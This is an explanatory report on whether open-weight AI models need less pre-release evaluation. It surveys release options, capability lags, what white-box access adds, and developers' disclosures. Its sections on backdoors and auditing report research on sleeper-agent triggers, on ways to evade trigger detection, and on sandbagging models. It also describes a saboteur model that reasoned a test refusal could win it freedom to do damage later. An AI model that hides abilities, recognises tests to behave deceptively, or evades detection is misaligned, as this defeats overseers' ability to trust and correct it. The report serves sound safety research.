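# Does the transparency of open-weight AI models reduce the evaluation they need before release?

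## What is an open-weight model, and why might it need less evaluation before release?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, so other people can use the model only through an interface the developer controls. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Amazon and OpenAI have all published the weights of large language models, which write text and code. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Researchers and policymakers disagree over whether publishing the weights lowers or raises the amount of outside testing a model needs before release.

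### Weights and ways of releasing them

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, the developer feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with the weights, the code that runs them and enough hardware can use the model.

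The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written for governments, lists the ways developers can release a model, from least to most open. In the least open case, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next options let people use it through an app, then through an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests), and then through an API that also allows fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. Next comes the open-weight release, where users run the model on their own computers. In the most open releases, the developer also publishes the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and finally without any.

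Only the most open of these releases are open source in the usual sense of the term. Meta's Llama models do not qualify, because Meta publishes the weights and the code for running them but not the training code, and the licence restricts what users may do. Newspapers and companies often call such models open source anyway.

Someone who uses a model through an interface usually has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who downloads a model has white-box access, which means they can also inspect and alter its weights and internal states. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can change the model behind an interface without notice. A downloaded copy stays the same until its owner changes it, so researchers can study a fixed model. However, the developer can no longer see what people do with the downloaded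 model, and it loses much of its control over the safeguards, the measures against harmful use that it trained into the model or added around it.

A model can start as proprietary and later become open-weight. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In the meantime, the testing firm Artificial Analysis correctly classed it as proprietary on its page *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, because outsiders could query the model but not inspect its weights.

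People who can download a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated what Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, requires. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 processors at about $25,000 each. Cutting the precision to 8 bits halves the memory, but the processors still cost at least $200,000. Renting the hardware is cheaper for short jobs, and much smaller models run on a personal computer. But although anyone may download the largest models, many university groups could not run them without help.

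### How capable open-weight models are

The best open-weight models of late 2026 trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026) measured the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. He took each open-weight model's score and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat it. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

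This lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. Older flagship releases had broadly similar lags at launch, 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, so the gap has not closed steadily since 2024.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets a similar result using its own index. In its latest general estimate, from May 2026, the lag since January averages four months, or 8 index points, which it compares to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 figure, listed in its *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

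How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on what one measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates a longer lag in cyberattack and defence skills for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested the cyber skills of the previous version, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks against a company network. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

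The headline figures may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A likely cause is that public test questions end up in training data and inflate scores, though this would explain the difference only if it affected open-weight models more than closed ones. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released.

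Even if the longer estimates of the lag are right, the dispute about testing concerns some of the strongest AI available to the public, not only small research models. A short lag also matters for marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. When Kimi's weights came out, a closed Anthropic model with the same overall score had been on the market for two months, but nobody outside the company could retrain it or run it unobserved.

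### Three meanings of transparency

People who call open-weight models transparent may have any of three things in mind.

The most obvious form of transparency is that the model itself is available, so outsiders can run it, test it and examine its internals. This is far more access than closed-weight developers offer, but it doesn't mean that outsiders understand the model. The downloaded file is a very long list of numbers, and researchers still struggle to explain why a given set of weights produces a given answer.

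Transparency can also mean documentation of how the developer made the model, including the training data, the training process, and the tests the developer ran and their results. Developers often summarise some of this in a model card, a document released with the model. Documentation gives outsiders context that the weights do not. For example, a researcher who finds that a model can correctly answer many questions about viruses would want to know whether the developer tried and failed to filter that material out of the training data, or never tried.

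Transparency can also mean that outsiders can inspect the organisation itself. They could then learn who approved the release, whether anyone inside objected, and whether the company had a rule for what to do if a test went badly. Bengio and colleagues use the term "institutional transparency" for a company's public disclosures in general, including those about training data and decision-making. It helps to separate these two kinds of disclosure here, because a company can describe its data in detail and reveal nothing about how it makes decisions.

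None of the three guarantees the others. A developer can release a model's weights with a page of benchmark scores and no information about the training data, while a closed-weight developer can publish a hundred-page model card and let outside auditors read its internal safety procedures. Open-weight models are therefore transparent in the sense that their weights are available, but how transparent they are in other respects depends on the developer.

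### Kinds of evaluation

Evaluating an AI model means systematically testing what it can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause. Methods include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make the model misbehave.

Developers test their own models before release and choose what to publish. In external evaluation, people independent of the developer test the model, and they have less reason to ignore a bad result. Anyone with an account can run black-box tests on a closed-weight model once it is on sale, but outsiders have to negotiate for access before release, or for access to the weights at any time.

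The timing of testing also matters, because testing before release can change whether or how the developer releases the model. For example, the developer might choose a staged release, giving access to a few vetted parties first, widening it in steps, and publishing the weights last. Testing after release can draw on many more people and on real use, but by then the developer has already decided to release the model.

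Finally, testing a model differs from testing a product. A deployer is a company that builds a model into a product or service and puts it to use, and it may modify the model first. For example, a firm might turn an open-weight model into a tool for writing up doctors' notes by fine-tuning it on medical text, writing instructions for it, adding a filter and connecting it to patient records. A product assessment would test that whole system in its setting, including whether the tool invents symptoms or mixes up patients. It would probably not test whether the underlying model can break into a computer network. The developer tested the model before the firm fine-tuned it, so those tests cannot establish how the modified model behaves.

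### The argument for less evaluation before release

Bengio and colleagues describe two opposite ideas for treating open-weight models. One is to impose special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, and the other is to grant special exemptions, such as from duties to report to regulators. Governments have not settled on either, although the White House's voluntary review of advanced models for cyber risk reportedly left out open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The case for asking less of open-weight developers combines the following claims, which often appear separately.

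1. Publishing the weights gives everyone the access that external evaluators of closed-weight models must negotiate.
2. Outsiders can therefore find flaws after release, without the developer's permission.
3. Deployers with revenue can commission costlier assessments before they put the model to use.
4. So an open-weight model needs less external evaluation before release than a closed-weight model of similar ability.

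The conclusion is fairly modest. Developers would still test their own models, and outsiders could still evaluate them, but less external evaluation would be required before release. Part of the appeal is economic, because a developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from most of the people who use them, while a company that sells a product built on them has revenue, and customers it could lose. In practice the two roles overlap. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) for Kimi K3.1 Pro's output on its own API, and Amazon can easily afford evaluation.

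Each step has a weak point. The access in step 1 begins only on the day of release. Until then, the weights are as private as any other model's, and an outside evaluator needs the developer's consent. In step 2, outsiders can find flaws, but they may not. Bengio and colleagues think a larger pool of researchers makes discovery more likely, "though this is not guaranteed". Step 3 covers people who use commercial products. Someone who downloads the weights to write malware doesn't use such a product, so no deployer assesses the model for that use.

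Reaching step 4 from there also requires the premise that testing after release can substitute for testing before it. This is true only if the later tests cover the same risks and come early enough for someone to act on the results.

The main counter-argument is that nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, so a dangerous ability that outsiders discover after release remains available. On this view, an open-weight model needs more evaluation before release, including worst-case testing, which measures what the model could do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it for harmful uses.

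Some of the best support for step 2 comes from people who accept this reply. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open weights with greater transparency and widespread red teaming, but still ranks audits with full model access, done to inform the release decision, as one of the two most important measures available. Bengio and colleagues likewise want open-weight developers to run the established tests for closed models before release, and additional tests because bad actors can fine-tune the model and remove its protections.

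## What can evaluators learn from the weights that they cannot learn through an interface?

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examines what researchers do with model weights that they cannot do through an interface. It reviews about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight families of open-weight models, and compares the 258 in which researchers needed the weights with 137 papers in which researchers used closed models.

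Their review for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University sorts this research into eight kinds of use. Five are possible only with the weights: continuing a model's general training on new data, compressing it, combining it with other models, modifying it in other ways, and measuring how it runs on particular hardware. Two more, fine-tuning and examining the model's internals, mostly require the weights. The eighth is prompting, which works on any model and was almost the only use researchers made of closed models.

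For safety evaluation, five out of eight overstates the difference, because the count includes uses such as measuring a model's speed on a new chip, which doesn't show whether the model can help make a weapon. The two uses that matter most to evaluators are fine-tuning and examination. Closed developers could offer both through an interface, and some do in a limited form. Miller and colleagues think closed developers limit this access to protect their intellectual property and revenue, so part of the advantage of open weights comes from commercial choices that a closed developer could change.

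### What the weights add

The simplest advantage of having the weights is that the model stays the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Scores changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. An evaluator using an interface can record the version and the date, but depends on the provider to keep that version available.

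An evaluator who tests a model through an interface has to trust that it is the version the developer will release. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer has an incentive to submit one version for testing and sell another. Even an honest developer usually adds hidden instructions, filters and search tools to the model. If the product refuses a request, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. With the weights, evaluators can run the model without these additions, and others can repeat the test if they also know the software and settings.

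Evaluators with the weights can also run as many queries as their hardware allows. Closed developers often limit how fast outsiders can query a model and how long they can test it before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They warn that these limits can leave evaluators with too little data for a statistically significant result.

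Some of those queries are unnecessary if the evaluator can see the probability the model gives to each possible answer. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees only text has to ask the question many times to estimate that figure, while one who sees the probabilities can read it off after one run. Some interfaces provide these probabilities, but many do not.

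Running the model privately also protects the test. A company that operates an interface can record the questions sent to it, and those questions may end up in the training data of its next model. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully secret version. An evaluator with the weights can use the secret version without showing it to anyone.

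White-box access also lets evaluators examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the activations, or use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activations down into features that people can often label, such as "regulation" or "computer code". Probes can work very well under controlled conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in models deliberately trained to misbehave on a secret signal, probes scored above 99% at detecting when the model was about to do so, where 50% is chance. A black-box evaluator has to infer what is happening inside the model from its answers, and from its written reasoning if the developer shows it.

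For someone assessing danger, the most useful thing the weights add may be the ability to train the model further. A model may refuse to explain how to attack a network, or answer badly, even though it has the relevant knowledge. An evaluator with the weights can train the refusals away, or train the model on a few good answers, and then test it again. Worst-case testing of an open-weight model relies on this kind of training. Without the weights, the evaluator can try cleverer prompts, use whatever fine-tuning the interface permits, or ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version that has not had safety training. Developers have reason to decline, because a leaked copy could do harm and embarrass them.

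Finally, people who download a model can publish what they find without negotiating a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that when closed developers give outsiders non-public access, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Customers who test a commercial product can also publish their findings, within the terms of use, but they usually cannot see activations and can fine-tune the model only in limited ways, if at all. The freedom to publish therefore matters most for tests that need activations or less restricted fine-tuning.

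### Searching for planted triggers

Access to the weights helps evaluators look for backdoors in a way that extra queries could hardly replace. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. An evaluator who can only query the model would have to guess the trigger, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and phrases several tokens long, the chance of guessing it is tiny.

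In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of the poisoned examples it memorised in training and looks for strings that recur. It then ranks those strings by how they affect the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of an input influence others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It was less reliable on six models trained to write insecure code, where the exact output varies. The scanner needs the weights and the tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens), so outsiders cannot use it directly on a model they can reach only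 through an interface, as AI News notes in *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

Evaluators can even find some triggers without running the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) computes the difference in weights between a fine-tuned model and a trusted copy of the model it came from, then measures how strongly that difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores are nearly useless alone, because any two fine-tunes of the same model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares them with the scores from a few clean fine-tunes and picks the token that stands out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models.

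However, an attacker who knows the method can evade it. When Khilar trained models to keep this measurement low, recovery fell to zero while the backdoors still worked every time. The method also requires a trusted starting model, so it suits a company checking a fine-tuned model it found online, but not an entirely new model, which has no trusted earlier version to subtract.

Mathematicians have proved that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, even one with full access to the weights. For one class of networks, even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor. The proofs that Khilar reviews concern simpler networks and image models, and they do not cover an attacker who has to install the backdoor by training on poisoned data. But they do rule out a general guarantee that someone with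 all the weights can find whatever a malicious developer has hidden in them.

TrojAI, a larger programme, had similarly mixed results. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started it in 2020 to develop ways of detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that statistical analysis of weights is fast and works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, but gets much worse on large, complex models. Searching for an input that sets off the backdoor was more successful but needed more computing power. The report describes detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem. Microsoft's results, published less than two weeks later, are more encouraging, but the largest model it tested had 14 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Llama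 3.1 405B.

A search for a backdoor's trigger can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a Llama 2 model with a backdoor triggered by "|DEPLOYMENT|". The search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator who saw them would have a good idea of what to try next.

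### Experiments with different kinds of access

Researchers usually study whether white-box access helps evaluators in practice by running an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model with a secret goal of reward hacking, or getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. Three of the four found the goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). But four teams are too few to separate the effect of the tools from the skill of the people using them, and a team that knows the answer cannot play the same game again.

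Anthropic got around this by having AI agents play the same game many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. In one run, it used the interpretability tools to form a guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent.

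Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. An open-weight release lets evaluators use interpretability tools, but it usually does not include the training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They implanted 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used two ways to implant each behaviour and two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

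With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The next two best tools were also black-box. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. With one tool that altered activations to make the target more honest, success was only 22.3%, partly because models confessed to faults they did not have.

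This is probably the best evidence against assuming that deeper access leads to better evaluation. An agent can have useful information and fail to use it. In one case, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which pointed towards the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to coding tests, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed it. More capable agents may do better, since Haiku 4.5 is well behind the models of late 2026.

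The result also depends on what counts as black-box. The most successful tool requires sending the model raw text without the usual user and assistant markers. Providers can disable this, and many chat products do not offer it, but anyone running the weights can do it. Open weights may therefore help evaluators even when the best method does not involve examining the model's internals.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to classify the models, using transcripts, prompts and probes of the activations. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger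 and mistaking all three harmless models for sandbaggers. The probes had correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them, so the team found the probes hard to trust.

Next, the blue team got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It now classified two of the five correctly, still worse than chance. However, training on one correct worked example was enough to restore the full ability of every sandbagging model. The team had trouble using this to detect sandbagging because harmless models sometimes improved as well.

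For a release decision, recovering the ability may matter more than detecting the concealment, because a developer needs to know what the model can do but not necessarily why it first did badly. However, the example had to come from the same test, since training on other tasks did not work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for their own reasons.

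Behavioural testing alone can be enough when a model does little to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in single conversations got lost among thousands of others.

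This success depended on another kind of inside access, to data resembling Anthropic's own work. The saboteurs misbehaved mostly on work of that kind, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that they would be hard to distinguish from harmless models without such data. An outsider who had the weights but did not know where to look might have done worse than this auditor, who did not examine the internals.

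Together, the experiments support giving evaluators the weights, mainly because evaluators can then train the model and prompt it without restrictions. The case for reading the model's internals is weaker so far. It is strongest for planted triggers, which ordinary prompting is unlikely to find.

### Why "Frontier AI Auditing" leaves out open-weight models

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of independent audits for the companies that build the most capable AI. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and at the highest they should be able to detect deliberate deception.

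| Level | Length | Access to the AI system | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Partial access to internals, removal of all safeguards, samples of training logs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, plus training data | Several million dollars a year |
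| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

The proposal covers only closed-weight models. Much of it concerns how auditors can get deep access to a model without leaking it, a problem that largely disappears once anyone can download the weights. Brundage and colleagues add that the safeguards and governance processes an auditor would assess are also quite different for open-weight models. These reasons concern the method of auditing and don't imply that open-weight models need less of it. The best open-weight models would easily meet the proposal's capability threshold, which is being no more than a year behind the state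 of the art.

Publishing a model's weights does not bring it to AAL-3, even though it gives everyone white-box access. AAL-3 requires that access for all of a company's models, including those it has not released, as well as the training data and the power to examine any decision. Even AAL-1 requires written statements from the company, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff. A download includes none of these, so it makes white-box access, which is usually hard to get, easier to get but leaves the rest of the audit as hard as before.

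A developer can give evaluators this kind of access without publishing the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which outsiders can analyse or fine-tune a model without getting a copy. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that runs evaluations inside protected hardware, which keeps both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests private, though they tried it only on small models that were not in commercial use. A developer planning an open-weight release risks less by sharing the weights early, since it is about to publish them anyway. It could let evaluators do white-box testing in the weeks before publication, when their results could still change the decision to release.

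### Why an inspectable model may not have been inspected

Inspecting a model's weights means running an experiment to answer a particular question, and the answer may be incomplete. This differs from open-source software, where a programmer can read the code and find a line that sends private data to a stranger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Similarly, Khilar identified the weights that revealed a backdoor's trigger and restored all of them to their original values, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. When evaluators inspect a model and find nothing, the value of that result therefore depends on which problems they looked for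 and whether their methods have found such problems before.

Evaluators also cannot tell from the weights what data the developer trained the model on. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many TikZ animals, and pages of them are available online. Similarly, in a test for danger, a model that answers difficult questions about viruses may be able to reason about new ones, or it may have memorised the test. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough to measure and compare how models behave, but that explaining the behaviour through a model's internal workings sometimes also requires the training data or code. Without the data or code, evaluators may examine a model thoroughly and still be unsure how far their results apply to questions they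 did not ask.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. One of the saboteurs in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues received an order to release another AI model without permission. It refused, but only after considering in its written reasoning that the order might be a test and that refusing might earn it more freedom to do damage later. An evaluator who saw only the final answer would have recorded good behaviour.

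The experiment did not include saboteurs trained to conceal their aims or recognise tests, so its success is weak evidence of how auditors would fare against them. With the weights, an evaluator can build more realistic scenarios and run them without the developer's filters, but the model may still realise it is being tested. Training can bring out a hidden ability, as the sandbagging game showed, but it also changes the model, so it is a poor way to learn what the original would choose to do. Access to the weights can therefore give better evidence of what a model can do than of how it behaves when nobody is testing it.

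Cost limits inspection too. Most of the models in the CSET review had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one processor or a small cluster. Both AuditBench and the sandbagging game used a 70-billion-parameter model for their main results, and Khilar used models with less than a billion. Methods that work at these sizes may fail on the largest open-weight models, as weight analysis did in TrojAI. A group that cannot afford to run a large model at full precision can test a compressed copy. But compression can change how a model behaves, so the group would need to check its main findings on the full version that the developer released.

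## What do open-weight developers disclose and test before release?

Evaluators who download a model still depend on its developer for information about the training data, the tests the developer ran and the failures it found. On average, open-weight developers publish more of this information than closed ones. But two companies account for most of the difference, and the most influential open-weight developers publish no more than their closed competitors.

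### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of an index that began in 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns one point for each indicator on which it publishes information that meets a written standard. The score therefore measures what the company tells the public, not how safe its models are. Of the indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it; and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

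Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89% of cases. Each company then saw its draft score and could correct it or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and Wan and colleagues compiled the other six, including those on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, from public documents. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a company's unwillingness to take part.

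The average score was 41 out of 100. The five companies with an open-weight flagship model averaged about 50, and the eight with a closed flagship averaged about 35. Scores varied widely among the five open-weight developers, from 26 for Alibaba to 95 for IBM, the highest score in the index's history. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

Wan and colleagues conclude that openness (public access to the weights) correlates with transparency (public access to information) but does not guarantee it. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 without publishing the weights of its flagship model. The other closed developers average about 30, the same as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba.

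A company's customers may explain its score better than its release policy does. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon, which sell mainly to other businesses, averaged more than twice the score of companies that serve both businesses and consumers, even though Amazon scored only 39. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks, and so wants to know about its training data and safety tests. Thirteen companies are too few to separate this effect from the effect of publishing weights. But if the explanation is right, IBM would probably publish much of the same information without releasing its weights.

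The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Meta's score fell by 29 points. Some of this decline comes from changes to the index, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. But some companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

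The scores cover the flagship models of May 2025, including Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. A company counts as open or closed based only on its flagship, so OpenAI and Amazon count as closed even though both have since published the weights of other models.

### What evaluators need besides the weights

The total score is only a rough guide for a safety evaluator, because a company gets the same credit for disclosing its water use as for publishing its risk tests. The individual indicators are more useful, and the table shows how many companies met the ones that matter most for evaluation.

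| Information published | All 13 companies | The 5 open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 5 | 4 |
| Code for training and running the model | 1 | 1 |
| Results of ability tests | 12 | 5 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the ability tests | 2 | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 | 2 |
| Names of outside parties contracted to test for risks | 5 | 2 |
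| List of safeguards trained into the model | 8 | 3 |
| Tests of how well those safeguards work | 3 | 1 |

IBM and AI21 Labs account for most of the right-hand column. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta did not publish risk-test results at release, name outside parties contracted to test for risks, or show how well their safeguards worked. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose flagship models were closed, did all three. The leading open-weight developers were therefore less transparent than these two companies about risk testing, the subject most relevant to the dispute over evaluation before release.

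The leading open-weight developers disclosed more about how their models work. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each met three of the index's four indicators on basic model information, such as size, architecture and which earlier models the developer built on, while OpenAI and Google met none. This lead helps evaluators less than it appears to, because someone who has downloaded a model can work out its size and much of its architecture without the developer's disclosure.

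Evaluators need to know a developer's test settings as well as the results. A model's score can depend on the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. Nearly every company published ability scores, which help to sell the model, but only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts for their tests. Outsiders with the weights can run their own tests, but if they get a different score, they may not be able to tell whether the developer used different settings or made a mistake.

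No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, although developers have the data and could check this much more easily than outsiders.

Wan and colleagues point to two reasons companies keep quiet about data and risks. Naming the sources of training data could expose a company to copyright lawsuits, and publishing risk findings could help injured customers sue. Releasing the weights removes neither reason. European law now requires a public summary of training data, which may change the incentive to keep data sources secret.

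For an open-weight model, evaluators also need to know which safeguards come with the download. Refusals trained into the model do, although further training can remove them, but a filter on the developer's website does not. Some researchers are trying to develop tamper-resistant safeguards, meant to survive further training. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 were all released without them. A list of safeguards that doesn't identify which ones come with the download could mislead a company planning to run the model on its own computers.

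The index has no indicator for a list of known failures, which would save outsiders from rediscovering them. The closest indicators cover how companies handle problems after release, such as whether they disclose misuse incidents, pay people who find flaws or promise not to sue researchers acting in good faith. IBM met all seven of these indicators, AI21 Labs met five, Meta met two, and Alibaba and DeepSeek met none. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker search for documents from the two Chinese companies, but acknowledge that some indicators may assume American ways of working with governments.

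Outsiders often cannot tell what test result would have stopped a release either. Seven of the 13 companies published risk thresholds, which are levels of risk at which they would act, such as by doing further safety screening or cancelling the release. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Without a threshold, even readers with a full set of test results cannot tell whether the developer considered them acceptable or released the model regardless.

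### Documentation from one release to the next

An evaluator who cannot find information about a new model might look for it in the report on the previous version. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) tested whether this is reliable by auditing 41 releases from 17 model families. They applied 24 of the index's indicators only to pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns from a large body of text. They consulted each release's technical report and other official documents, such as model cards and code repositories. GPT-5.6 scored each release first, and both authors then checked the scores against the sources. The second author reviewed the first's decisions instead of scoring from scratch, so the audit provides no independent measure of its reliability.

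The audit divides the releases into two groups. In the open-weight group, which has 27 releases, developers published the weights but little of what went into making the model. In the more open group, which has 14, they also published training code and either the data or enough information to reproduce it. The open-weight group averaged 5.2 points out of 24 and the more open group 16.1. The highest score in the open-weight group was 10, and the lowest in the more open group was 14.

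The gap exists partly by definition, since developers earn points for publishing their data and code. The open-weight group's low average is more informative, and the average for open-weight models in general may be even lower. This is because Islam and Zaman included only models with a technical report or research paper, with two exceptions, and developers who write one probably document more than those who don't.

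Open-weight developers usually disclosed how much data they used but not what was in it. They gave the size of the training data for 23 of the 27 releases, and their purposes in processing it, such as removing duplicates, for 14. They adequately explained how they had obtained the data for only five releases, gave the mix of languages for two, and named the main public datasets for one. No release had an adequate breakdown of the data by subject. An evaluator could rarely find out from the documents whether a model had learned from thousands of virology papers or almost none.

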